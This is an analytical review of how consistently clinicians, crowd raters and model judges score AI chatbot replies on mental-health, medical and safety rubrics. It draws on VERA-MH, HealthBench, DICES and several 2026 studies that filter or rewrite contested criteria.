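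The psychiatrists may not have judged the eight criteria separately. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so one added little to the other. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.901, compared with 0.397 for A and 0.051 for C. C's correlation is low partly because C's boundaries scores hardly varied, but B's high correlation suggests that a general impression of the reply determined both scores.

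### Six clinicians and 90 conversations

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the study that validated VERA-MH, had clinicians score whole conversations. Language models played ten invented users with different levels of suicide risk, who talked with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists, from a group of six clinicians, scored each of the 90 conversations. Their answers to the 30 items on the form determined whether the conversation was rated best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant on each of the five criteria.

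Krippendorff's alpha across all ratings was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). The three clinicians each made 450 judgments, one for each criterion in each conversation. They were unanimous on 336, split two to one on 113, and gave three different ratings on one. On average, two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time.

In 63 of the 229 pairs of ratings that differed (27.5%), one clinician chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm". These pairs came from 32 of the 450 judgments (about 7%).

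The overall alpha also combines criteria that produced very different ratings:

| Criterion | "High potential for harm" ratings, out of 270 | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects Potential Risk | 4 | Failed to recognise the risk |
| Confirms Risk | 145 | Never checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe |
| Guides to Human Care | 134 | Gave no valid round-the-clock crisis resource |
| Supportive Conversation | 2 | One blaming statement, one overly validating statement |
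| Follows AI Boundaries | 37 | Diagnosed the user |

Two criteria account for 87% of the worst ratings, and both mostly concern whether the chatbot asked or provided something specific. Clinicians gave the worst rating only twice for a harmful tone and never for encouraging the user to rely on AI, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether they can agree on when warmth becomes harmful or when a chatbot fosters dependence.

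The alphas for the separate criteria are in a supplement, and the main text says only that they varied and were less precise than the overall figure. But the 34% disagreement on "Guides to Human Care" gives an upper limit for that criterion's alpha. If 34% is the share of conversations on which the three clinicians were not unanimous, pairs of clinicians disagreed about 23% of the time. Half of the ratings on this criterion were "high potential for harm". Even if the rest were spread evenly over the other three ratings, chance disagreement would be only about 67%. Alpha is then at most 1 − 0.23 / 0.67, or 0.66. If the 34% refers to pairs, this limit is lower.

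On the criterion that covers whether a suicidal person is directed to human help, the lower limit of 0.66 is below the 0.70 that the team required for overall agreement. It is still far better than any level of agreement in the psychiatrists' study, but readers who see only the 0.77 would overestimate how well clinicians agree on this criterion.

### How well the model judges found serious failures

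The VERA-MH team compared four model judges with the clinicians' majority ratings. The majority rating was "high potential for harm" for 106 judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the fewest of these, 82 (77%), and GPT-5.2 identified the most, 90 (85%), but still missed 16.

Among the judges, Sonnet 4.5 agreed most with the clinicians (alpha 0.82) but had the lowest sensitivity, while GPT-5.2 had the highest sensitivity but a lower alpha (0.78). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but an evaluator who chose a judge by alpha alone would have chosen the one that missed the most harm. Repeating the scoring would not reveal the missed harm either, because each judge's scores barely changed over five runs (alphas from 0.92 to 0.98).

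The team also compared the main judge, GPT-4o, with the psychologists' ratings alone and obtained an alpha of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 for the majority ratings. This is weak confirmation because the two sets of ratings were nearly identical. The psychologist was in the minority in only seven of the 113 two-to-one splits, compared with the roughly 38 expected if all three clinicians had been equally likely to dissent. The psychologists may have dissented less often because they had better judgment or because they understood the form better, but the counts don't show which.

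### Explaining the gap

The 0.77 for VERA-MH pools several criteria, whereas the psychiatrists' ICCs of 0.087 to 0.295 do not. The psychiatrists' alpha averaged 0.03 across the eight criteria and rose to 0.15 when the criteria were pooled. It is therefore fairer to compare the 0.77 with 0.15, and the gap is still very large.

The "not relevant" rating doesn't explain the clinicians' agreement either. When clinicians agree that there is no suicide risk, the other four criteria are automatically rated "not relevant", so one shared judgement counts as five agreements. The team recalculated alpha without those automatic ratings, and also with a version for ordered scales that left out "not relevant" altogether. Alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.81 across these checks.

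Exact agreement is easier when clinicians have fewer ratings to choose from. The comparison below adds results from three other sets of clinicians' scores described earlier. It shows the share of cases in which two clinicians gave the same score, with no correction for chance.

| Scores | Choices | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Five points | 34% |
| VERA-MH, early trial | Four, after two were merged | 43% |
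| OpenAI, sensitive conversations | Desirable or undesirable | 71–77% |
| HealthBench | Criterion met or not met | About 78% |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Four | 83% |

The two VERA-MH results are the most informative pair because they come from the same project and involve four choices each, yet agreement nearly doubled. The number of choices cannot explain that increase, but the conversations, the training and the questions all changed. The VERA-MH team also cites *MindEval*, a 2025 benchmark for mental-health support, as an example of clinicians rating quality and helpfulness with substantial inconsistency. Those are broad questions, like most of the ones the psychiatrists answered.

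The choice of raters probably explains some of the gap. Jafari and colleagues deliberately recruited psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches. The VERA-MH clinicians were colleagues at Spring Health and may have followed the same company policies on risk. Feedback during the study doesn't seem to have increased their agreement, since alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 by the end. Their initial training may have mattered more.

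Spring Health had reasons to want a good result. It paid for the study and employed all the authors, who held equity in its parent company. It had also already announced VERA-MH as a standard for whether chatbots meet strict clinical safety requirements (Spring Health, 2025). This does not show that anyone influenced the scores, and the team has published the conversations and ratings so that others can check them. But agreement among six colleagues is weak evidence that clinicians elsewhere would agree.

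Both panels are also too small to represent their professions. A confidence interval calculated by resampling conversations, as in the VERA-MH study, shows how the result might change with other conversations scored by similar raters, but not how it might change with a different group of clinicians. The psychiatrists' result for boundaries depends heavily on C, since A's and B's averages were only 0.28 apart. To investigate such effects, other researchers need to know who the raters were and what they were told. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), another study of mental-health chatbots, includes its clinicians' professional characteristics and full instructions in its supplement.

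The material also differed. In VERA-MH, 31% of ratings were "best practice" and 24% were "high potential for harm", and raters can more easily agree beyond chance when conversations differ clearly. The VERA-MH clinicians could also read up to 20 turns with the same user, whereas the psychiatrists saw one message and one reply. Psychiatrist B described having to imagine who would receive the reply, and suspected that colleagues imagined someone else.

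Agreement depended on the chatbot in both studies. The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries when GPT-5 had written the reply. In the VERA-MH study, agreement between the main judge and the clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. These figures are uncertain because there were only 30 conversations for each chatbot, but they are a reason to check reliability again when evaluators add a new chatbot.

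### Agreeing on a rule

The most plausible explanation for much of the gap is that the VERA-MH clinicians answered narrower questions. The psychiatrists had to decide how well a reply communicated its limits. The VERA-MH clinicians judged whether the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI, and the rubric classifies failure to do so as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". That rule settles the dispute between psychiatrists A and C before scoring starts. Even if C considered it far too lenient and A found it fussy, both could apply it and give the same rating.

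This explanation weakens the claim by Jafari and colleagues that experts' disagreement about such material is irreducible. Clinicians can score a chatbot's response to suicide risk fairly consistently if somebody first decides which actions count and how serious each omission is. The VERA-MH team made those decisions with advice from outside clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The six raters' agreement shows that they could follow the resulting rules, but they might not have chosen those rules themselves.

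For a support chatbot, VERA-MH therefore solves only part of the psychiatrists' problem. An evaluator can use its questions to check whether the chatbot asked about suicide and gave a working crisis number, but must still make harder judgments, such as whether a warm reply helps an isolated user or encourages dependence.

Consistent scoring also does not establish that chatbots which follow the rules keep people safer. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide were only slightly better than chance, so even unanimous clinicians can be wrong about risk. In the abstract of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* submitted in February 2026, the VERA-MH team described the clinicians' ratings as a "gold-standard" reference and claimed support for the evaluation's clinical validity. In the published abstract, the team claimed only reliability.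 Ratings of simulated conversations cannot support more than that without evidence about real users.

Swapping the rubrics would help distinguish between some of these explanations. The three psychiatrists could score the VERA-MH conversations with its 30-item form, and the Spring Health clinicians could score the 360 replies on the eight broader criteria. Both teams have released the material needed to do this. If each group agreed well on the narrow form and poorly on the broad criteria, the difference in agreement would come mainly from the questions. If the psychiatrists still disagreed when using the form, the Spring Health clinicians' agreement would more likely be due to their shared employer and training.

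## Where disagreement comes from in large sets of ratings

With enough ratings, researchers can estimate how much disagreement comes from the criteria, the raters and the transcripts. The usual method is *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It can divide the variation in ratings among any number of sources, extending the intraclass correlation, which divides it only among items, raters and a remainder.

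### Splitting the variance

Suppose several clinicians each score the same transcripts from the support chatbot on every criterion in a rubric. The theory treats each score as an overall average plus seven independent adjustments, so the variances of the adjustments add up to the total variance. The shares in this table are invented.

| Component | What it captures | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
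| Transcript | Some conversations are better on every criterion | 0.20 |
| Rater | Some clinicians are stricter about everything | 0.10 |
| Criterion | Some criteria are easier to satisfy | 0.15 |
| Transcript × rater | A clinician likes one conversation more than colleagues do | 0.05 |
| Transcript × criterion | A conversation handles a crisis well but fosters dependence | 0.15 |
| Rater × criterion | A clinician is strict about dependence but not about crisis numbers | 0.10 |
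| Residual | One clinician's view of one conversation on one criterion, plus lapses | 0.25 |

For scores on a single criterion, the transcript and transcript × criterion components represent real differences between transcripts, and they total 0.35. The four components that involve raters or the residual represent disagreement, and they total 0.50. The easiness of the criterion is left out because it affects every transcript equally. One clinician's score therefore has a reliability of 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.50), or 0.41.

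Averaging ratings from several clinicians divides the disagreement by the number of clinicians. The average would have a reliability of 0.68 with three clinicians and 0.78 with five. Rewriting the criteria so that everyone applied the same rule would remove the rater × criterion component, but would raise one clinician's reliability only to 0.47. If that component were 0.30 and the residual 0.05, the same rewrite would raise one clinician's reliability to 0.64.

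The residual is the hardest component to interpret because, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains, an interaction cannot be separated from random noise without repeated trials. If each clinician scores each transcript only once, an analyst cannot tell whether an unusual score reflects a considered opinion or a moment's inattention.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same method to whole AI systems, using language models' results on several safety benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance that reflects consistent differences between models, was only 0.25, mainly because models did well on some benchmarks and badly on others. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the coefficient to 0.58, but the total then contained no evidence about sycophancy. The increase could also be due to chance, because the study had at most six models and both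 estimates had confidence intervals from 0 to almost 0.9.

A low coefficient can also occur when raters agree. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), safety calibration was the only dimension with a coefficient below 0.80. It had a coefficient of 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. An evaluator who required 0.70 would have removed this safety dimension, even though the low coefficient had little to do with the raters.

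### Physicians' judgments in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas divided up the variance in the 60,896 yes-or-no HealthBench judgments mentioned earlier. The 186 physicians had judged 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion, and disagreed on 22.5% of them.

The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the judgments and the physician for 2.4%, leaving 81.8% as residual. Physicians therefore differed little in how strict they were overall, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points in how often they said a reply met a criterion.

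The 81.8% residual includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between replies, such as one sending a patient to hospital when another does not, because the statistical model had no term for the case. The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians disagree, or about 0.11 of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore made up about 61% of the total, and real differences between replies on the same criterion about 23%. On these figures, chance-corrected agreement within a criterion would average a little under 0.3.

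Borgohain and Mariathas then analysed which cases the physicians disagreed on. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method. Knowing the criterion is much more useful for predicting whether a reply will pass than for predicting whether two physicians will agree on it.

Even so, some criteria could be much less reliable than others. Whether a particular pair of physicians disagrees is partly chance, which the criterion cannot explain. The simplest method's estimate of 3.9% corresponds to a standard deviation of about eight percentage points between the criteria's disagreement rates. With that spread, physicians could easily disagree on 14% of cases for one criterion and 31% for another.

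Dropping the criteria with the highest disagreement rates would still leave most of the disagreement. If the rates follow a bell curve and each criterion has the same number of cases, removing the worst third of the criteria would lower the overall disagreement rate from 22.5% to about 18%. It would also discard many judgments on which physicians agreed, because even on a criterion with a disagreement rate of 35%, they agree in 65% of cases.

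### What contested cases have in common

Missing information was one of the few features that clearly distinguished contested cases. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the users' messages by the kind of uncertainty they involved. They called uncertainty *reducible* when it came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which a further question might resolve, and *irreducible* when it came from medicine itself and even a full history would not settle the answer.

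| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of disagreement with those for messages without uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty more than doubled the odds, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This is plausible, because physicians can agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unclear, but when a user hasn't mentioned a patient's age or medication, each physician may imagine a different patient.

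These labels explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, but resolving the reducible uncertainty could have a larger practical benefit. If the cases with reducible uncertainty had the same disagreement rate as the other cases, the rate across all 8,526 cases would fall by about three-tenths, from 19.2% to 13.3%.

That calculation assumes that the missing information caused the disagreement. The comparison did not adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying. Responses to messages with missing information may more often be judged on whether the chatbot asked for it, which may be harder to judge than other criteria. If so, adding a patient's age to the message would remove less of the disagreement than calculated.

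Other features were less useful:

- Criteria with more value-laden wording had more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only about 1.2% of the variance.
- No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often their cases caused disagreement.
- Removing the judgments of seven physicians with unusual pass rates lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.
- A predictor using simple features, such as length and wording, scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance.

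Physicians also tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and to disagree about those in between. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a reply that almost everyone passes leaves little room for disagreement, but a weaker version remained after a partial correction for this effect.

Disagreement between raters in HealthBench therefore seems to depend more on the case than on the criterion. Clinicians rating the support chatbot might agree that telling a user to avoid her friends fosters dependence and that a brief greeting does not, but disagree about a warm reply to someone who has mentioned being lonely. Dropping the dependence criterion because of the lonely user's case would also discard the two judgments they agree on.

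### The limits of two raters

In 94.1% of HealthBench cases, only two physicians judged the reply. If 90% of all physicians would pass a reply, two chosen at random will split 18% of the time. If physicians are evenly divided, two of them will agree half the time. Whether two physicians agree is therefore weak evidence of whether a case is contested. Chance in which physicians are chosen also limits how much of the disagreement any feature of a case can explain.

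The data also don't show whether a rating reflects a firm opinion or a lapse of attention. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency within individual physicians could account for 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this on a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The estimate is speculative because no HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, and reading a biopsy is a different task.

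### Would an agreement filter remove the safety themes?

HealthBench groups its cases into seven themes. The disagreement rate was highest for context seeking (30.0%), which concerns whether the chatbot asks for information it needs, followed by emergency referrals (25.8%). It was lowest for hedging (19.2%), which concerns whether the chatbot expresses suitable uncertainty.

A rule that removed any theme with more than 25% disagreement would therefore remove emergency referrals and keep hedging. That would be bad for safety, because failing to send someone to hospital can kill them. The higher disagreement on emergency referrals also fits Jafari and colleagues' finding that psychiatrists' scores differed more for replies about suicidal thoughts than for those about ADHD.

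However, filtering by an agreement coefficient instead of raw disagreement could change which theme is removed first. With hypothetical pass rates of 50% for replies about emergencies and 90% for replies about hedging, their disagreement rates of 25.8% and 19.2% would correspond to kappas of about 0.48 and −0.07. A filter based on kappa would then remove hedging first, even though raters disagreed more often about emergencies.

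Evaluators usually filter individual criteria rather than whole themes, and criteria within a theme can differ more than the themes do. The HealthBench figures are a good reason to check what an agreement filter removes, but they are not enough to show that it would affect safety criteria the most.

### Raters' backgrounds and the DICES dataset

HealthBench has many cases and few raters for each. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, instead had many people rate each conversation. In the better-balanced of their two sets, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 supplied 36,400 overall ratings.

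Each rater answered 16 questions about matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made that person's overall rating "unsafe". About 33% of the ratings were unsafe, just over 60% were safe, and the rest were unsure.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Sixty-one raters called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

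If those percentages held in larger populations, a majority of five randomly chosen Black raters would call the conversation unsafe about 84% of the time, compared with about 25% for a majority of five White raters. Adding more raters from only one of these groups would make the result more consistent without making it more representative. Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

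The main analysis covered 252 raters and 1,340 conversations from both DICES sets. It used a *multilevel model*, which estimates a separate tendency for each rater and each conversation. Together, those tendencies explained about 59% of the variance in ratings. Adding the raters' race, gender, age and education, along with the phase of data collection, raised this only to 60%.

Background may still matter despite that small increase, because the model already had an estimate of each rater's strictness, and background can only help explain why raters differ in strictness. The personal details and the collection phase alone explained 28% of the variance. But some of this came from the phase, which had some of the largest effects and partly reflected a change in the conversations, so the share due to background alone is unknown.

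Race and gender had clearer effects in combination than separately. For example, the model estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call it unsafe. Age also had a clear effect, but the paper contradicts itself about whether older or younger raters reported more harm. Some groups were very small (only ten raters were Indigenous), so the estimates for those groups should be treated with particular caution.

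Aroyo and colleagues also compared the crowd with trust and safety experts. One expert labelled each conversation and a pool of five others checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The average of 104 raters is very stable, so recruiting more people like them would not have closed this gap.

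The experts were not necessarily right. They also wrote rating guidelines for the company, and the questions covered company rules, such as those on promoting brands. A member of the public could reasonably see no danger in some of these conversations. But an evaluator who used the crowd's majority rating as the reference label would count many of the experts' warnings as mistakes.

Screening raters for disagreement can also make them look more alike than the population they represent. Homan and colleagues report that disagreeing with others unusually often was one reason to examine a rater's work. The team then checked the responses by hand, but a sincere rater with unusual standards was still more likely to come under suspicion.

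### Measuring individual strictness

The *Rasch model*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates how strict each rater is while allowing for differences between the items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version of it for their correction of the summary scores. For ratings of conversations, it can take this form:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

P_k is the probability of a rating in category k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of a rating in the category below. B is how harmful the conversation is, D is how hard the question makes it to report harm, C is the rater's reluctance to report it, and F_k is the difficulty of moving up to category k. The model places B, D, C and F_k on one scale, whose units are called logits.

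In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the ratings that five DICES raters gave 100 conversations. The raters' values for C spanned 2.49 logits, so for the same conversation and question, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories were about 12 times as great for the rater most inclined to choose it as for the rater least inclined to. The paper calls the least inclined rater the most "severe", although that rater reported the least harm.

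Pairs of these raters gave the same rating only 28% to 63% of the time, but each rater's answers fitted the model acceptably. Niu and colleagues conclude that the raters applied their own standards consistently. This supports the idea that personal standards are stable, at least within one round of rating.

The precise figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. Niu and colleagues describe a pool of 123 raters, which includes the 19 whose work Aroyo and colleagues rejected. If they drew five raters at random from that pool, the chance that at least one was a rejected rater was better than even. The rater most reluctant to report harm gave scores close to zero throughout, which could reflect a high threshold for harm or a lack of attention. The questions also measured more than one kind of harm, so a single number for each rater's strictness leaves out some of the differences between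 raters.

### Why strictness affects sample size

When the same people rate many conversations, their strictness affects every result. Averaging over more conversations reduces the effect of which conversations the evaluator happened to choose, but only adding raters can make a strict panel less strict.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters when comparing two AI models. They repeatedly resampled the DICES ratings to simulate one model that answered as the raters did and another with some of its answers randomly changed. A good test should show that the first model is better. One version of the simulation kept the same raters across all the conversations, while the other drew raters separately for each conversation, treating a strict person's ratings as unrelated to one another.

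Ignoring who gave each rating made the results look too certain. With 30% of the second model's answers changed and a budget of 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for a comparison of accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew raters separately and 0.045 when it kept the same raters. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. With 20% changed, drawing raters separately gave a significant result with 25,000 ratings, but keeping the same raters did not give one even with 50,000.

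The best way to divide the ratings among conversations also changed. With 1,000 ratings in total, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on a measure that compared the full spread of ratings for each conversation, not just the majority vote. With 100 raters each, only ten conversations can be rated. The best number could be even higher, because 100 was the largest tested.

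Not every evaluation needs 100 raters. In a dataset of toxic comments, which groups of people had rated in batches of 20, a single rater per comment was best for measuring accuracy. Accounting for the batches still increased the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500. The simulated models also differed only by random changes, whereas real models differ more systematically. The finding most likely to carry over seems to be that an analysis should keep track of who gave each rating.

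### Do experts have stable personal standards?

Jafari and colleagues concluded that each of their three psychiatrists had applied a different clinical standard. In HealthBench, a physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance, but this does not rule out similar differences, because the figure measures general strictness. A physician who is strict about emergencies and relaxed about tone can have an average pass rate and still apply a distinctive standard.

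Borgohain and Mariathas also added a term for each combination of physician and criterion. This halved the share of variance due to the criterion and left the residual unchanged. Up to about 8% of the variance may therefore reflect how individual physicians read particular criteria, though some of that could come from differences in the replies each physician judged.

Other personal standards would remain in the residual. One of the psychiatrists cared most about whether the user would seek help, which depends on the user and the reply as well as the criterion. HealthBench cannot distinguish such a standard from a lapse of attention.

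General strictness did matter in the psychiatrists' study, but mostly on some criteria. On boundaries, the published averages and intraclass correlation suggest that strictness accounted for more than half of the variance. On active listening, the psychiatrists' average scores were only 0.40 of a point apart. The wording of the question may explain much of the contrast with HealthBench, since the psychiatrists scored broad qualities while the HealthBench physicians decided whether a reply met a stated requirement.

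The evidence for stable standards is therefore strongest for broad questions about safety. It does not show that such standards cause most of the disagreement among experts who apply specific criteria. To find out, researchers would need a group of experts to score the same cases on the same criteria more than once.

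## Experiments that rewrite or remove contested criteria

Evaluators who find a criterion unreliable can remove it or rewrite it. Several studies from 2026 have tried one or the other, mostly with model judges in place of human raters. Both methods can make judges agree more, but there is less evidence that they bring the judges' scores closer to human scores.

### Removing criteria on which model judges disagree

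Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, describe a filter that needs no human labels. Several model judges apply a criterion to a set of replies, and the researchers count the replies on which all the judges give the same verdict. They then estimate the criterion's *measurability*:

measurability = (1 + unanimous replies) / (2 + all replies)

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when there are few replies. Measurability is 10 / 12, or 0.83, if the judges are unanimous on nine replies out of ten, and 0.75 if they are unanimous on eight. The strictest version of the filter keeps only criteria that reach 0.80, and the judges' majority vote then decides each score.

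The team tested the filter on JudgmentBench, a collection of 30 legal tasks with 457 criteria and human labels. Agreement between the judges' majority vote and the human labels rose from a kappa of 0.604 on all the criteria to 0.743 on those the filter kept. Removing criteria can raise kappa without the judges scoring any criterion better.

Chen and colleagues don't report how many JudgmentBench criteria the filter kept, or which ones. In two sets of financial tasks, the same cut-off removed 338 of 624 criteria and 114 of 195, more than half in each case. Chen and colleagues class JudgmentBench as predominantly high-risk, so the filter must have removed some criteria for high-risk tasks, but the paper doesn't show whether those criteria concerned the worst violations.

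In a different high-risk set, a stricter "hard filter" removed every criterion, although each of the team's test sets had at least 254. The paper does not make clear whether the filter removed them because the judges disagreed or because the tested models did not differ on them.

On JudgmentBench, a criterion's measurability was also a poor predictor of how well judges' labels matched human labels. The correlation was 0.127, so measurability explained less than 2% of the variation in agreement. The correlations were much higher on the financial tasks (0.589 and 0.558), but the reference labels there also came from language models. The weak result on JudgmentBench may be partly because the judges were too lenient. They gave positive labels 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for people, and judges who share a lenient standard can agree with each other on labels that are wrong.

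Measurability has no correction for chance either, which matters when harm is rare. Suppose three judges each independently flag a random 5% of replies for encouraging self-harm. They will be unanimous on about 86% of replies, nearly always because none flagged anything, so the filter will keep the self-harm criterion. Suppose instead that half the replies foster dependence and that each judge independently classifies 90% of all replies correctly. The judges will be unanimous on only 73%, and the filter will remove the dependence criterion even though their majority vote is right 97% of the time.

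*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule. Language models wrote 14,450 criteria for 104 questions that users had put to a financial research service. Three model judges then applied each criterion to ten reports answering the same question, and the criterion was kept only if all three agreed on every report. This left 3,687 criteria, about a quarter of the original set.

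Fewer criteria satisfy this rule as an evaluation grows. Chen and colleagues analysed 843 of the same project's criteria and found that the rule would keep 80% of them with one report, 50% with four and 27% with ten. An evaluator who added more chatbots to a comparison would therefore lose criteria even though their wording had not changed.

A second filter removed another 1,087 criteria because the majority verdict was the same for all ten reports. Every report passed 1,056 of them and failed the other 31. Removing these makes sense for ranking products, since they don't distinguish between them. In a safety evaluation, however, a criterion that every chatbot fails could be the most important finding, and a later version may still fail a criterion that every chatbot now passes. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) keeps two rules for this reason, even though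 they may never reject a reply in its current dataset.

Luan and colleagues checked their judges against three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, on 4,052 pairs of a criterion and a report.

| | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split |
|---|---|---|
| Judges unanimous | 2,867 | 569 |
| Judges split | 245 | 371 |

When both groups were unanimous, they gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time, which strongly supports the criteria that remain. But the analysts were unanimous on 40% of the pairs that split the judges, so the filter discards some criteria that experts can score consistently. Luan and colleagues accept this loss because they prefer a small, dependable set of criteria to a larger, noisier one. The filter also misses most of the disagreement between experts, because the judges were unanimous on 569 of the 940 pairs that split the analysts.

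### Which criteria a filter would remove

FinResearchBench II does not break down the 10,763 criteria that failed the unanimity test by kind. The team had a single judge score 6,625 criteria three times, and it changed its verdict on 10.0% of criteria about insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions. If disagreement between judges follows the same pattern, criteria about insight would be less likely to pass the unanimity test across ten reports.

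*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides more direct evidence about importance. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to apply 931 criteria to answers from three AI research systems. The designers of the criteria had given each one a weight from 1 to 3.

| Weight | Judgments | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
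| 3 (core) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The judges agreed least about the least important criteria, so a filter based on their agreement would not have singled out the core ones for removal. But on answers from Gemini DeepResearch, the highest-scoring system, kappa fell from 0.417 for weight 1 to 0.314 for weight 3. Raw agreement on those answers rose from 73.0% to 77.2%, so kappa probably fell more because this system met the core criteria so often than because they were hard to score. Whether a filter would have removed the core criteria first for this system therefore depends on whether it used kappa or raw agreement.

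The two judges also disagreed more often about critical analysis, such as whether an answer assessed the strengths and limits of a method. They disagreed on 27.9% of these judgments, compared with 21.5% overall and 14% to 15% for criteria with words suggesting lists or depth. A filter would therefore tend to leave less critical analysis in a rubric. This pattern is uncertain because Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, and some of the groups are very small.

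Much of the disagreement may have come from the judges rather than the criteria. In 75% of the 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion as met and Sonnet 4.5 marked it as not met. If one judge is more lenient, an evaluator who removes the disputed criteria is treating a difference between judges as a fault in the rubric.

### Rewriting the contested clauses

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether disagreement between judges can show which parts of a rubric need rewriting. The judges were three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5), GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

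Han and Kim used three datasets that already had human labels. They took 400 items from SummEval, a set of news summaries that three experts had scored for qualities such as coherence. They took another 1,000 from the physicians' judgments released with HealthBench, and 360 from USR Topical-Chat, a set of replies in conversations about general topics, scored by three annotators. They set aside a fifth of the source articles or conversations for developing the new wording.

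An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split the instructions for each quality into separate clauses. In HealthBench, each of the 34 existing criteria counted as a clause. The judges then applied every clause to the development items, and Han and Kim selected the clauses on which pairs of judges disagreed most often. For each quality, they selected at most half of the clauses and no more than five. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, using the items the judges had disagreed on and the reasons they gave. The new clause could include examples if the judges had unanimously passed some items and unanimously failed others. Neither the selection nor the rewriting used human labels.

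Earlier research had found that almost any edit that adds examples or context can raise agreement. Han and Kim therefore created a control rubric, in which the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those they had not selected. They also fixed their hypotheses and tests in a dated protocol before the main scoring, but did not register it with an outside registry. They counted an increase in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

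The table shows the change after the editor rewrote the contested clauses, with 95% confidence intervals. Agreement with people is on a different scale for each dataset.

| Dataset | Alpha among judges, compared with the original rubric | Alpha among judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
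| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting clauses chosen by disagreement increased agreement among the judges more than rewriting other clauses did. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The interval for this change makes a large improvement unlikely but does not rule out a small gain or loss.

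The other two datasets showed no effect by the standards Han and Kim had set. Agreement with physicians fell on HealthBench and alpha rose on USR, both with intervals that exclude zero, but neither change was significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

HealthBench was also a weak test, because the editor rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the items. Alpha on those items would have had to rise by roughly 0.3 to raise overall alpha by 0.05. None of the five rewritten criteria included examples, so they differed from the originals only in wording.

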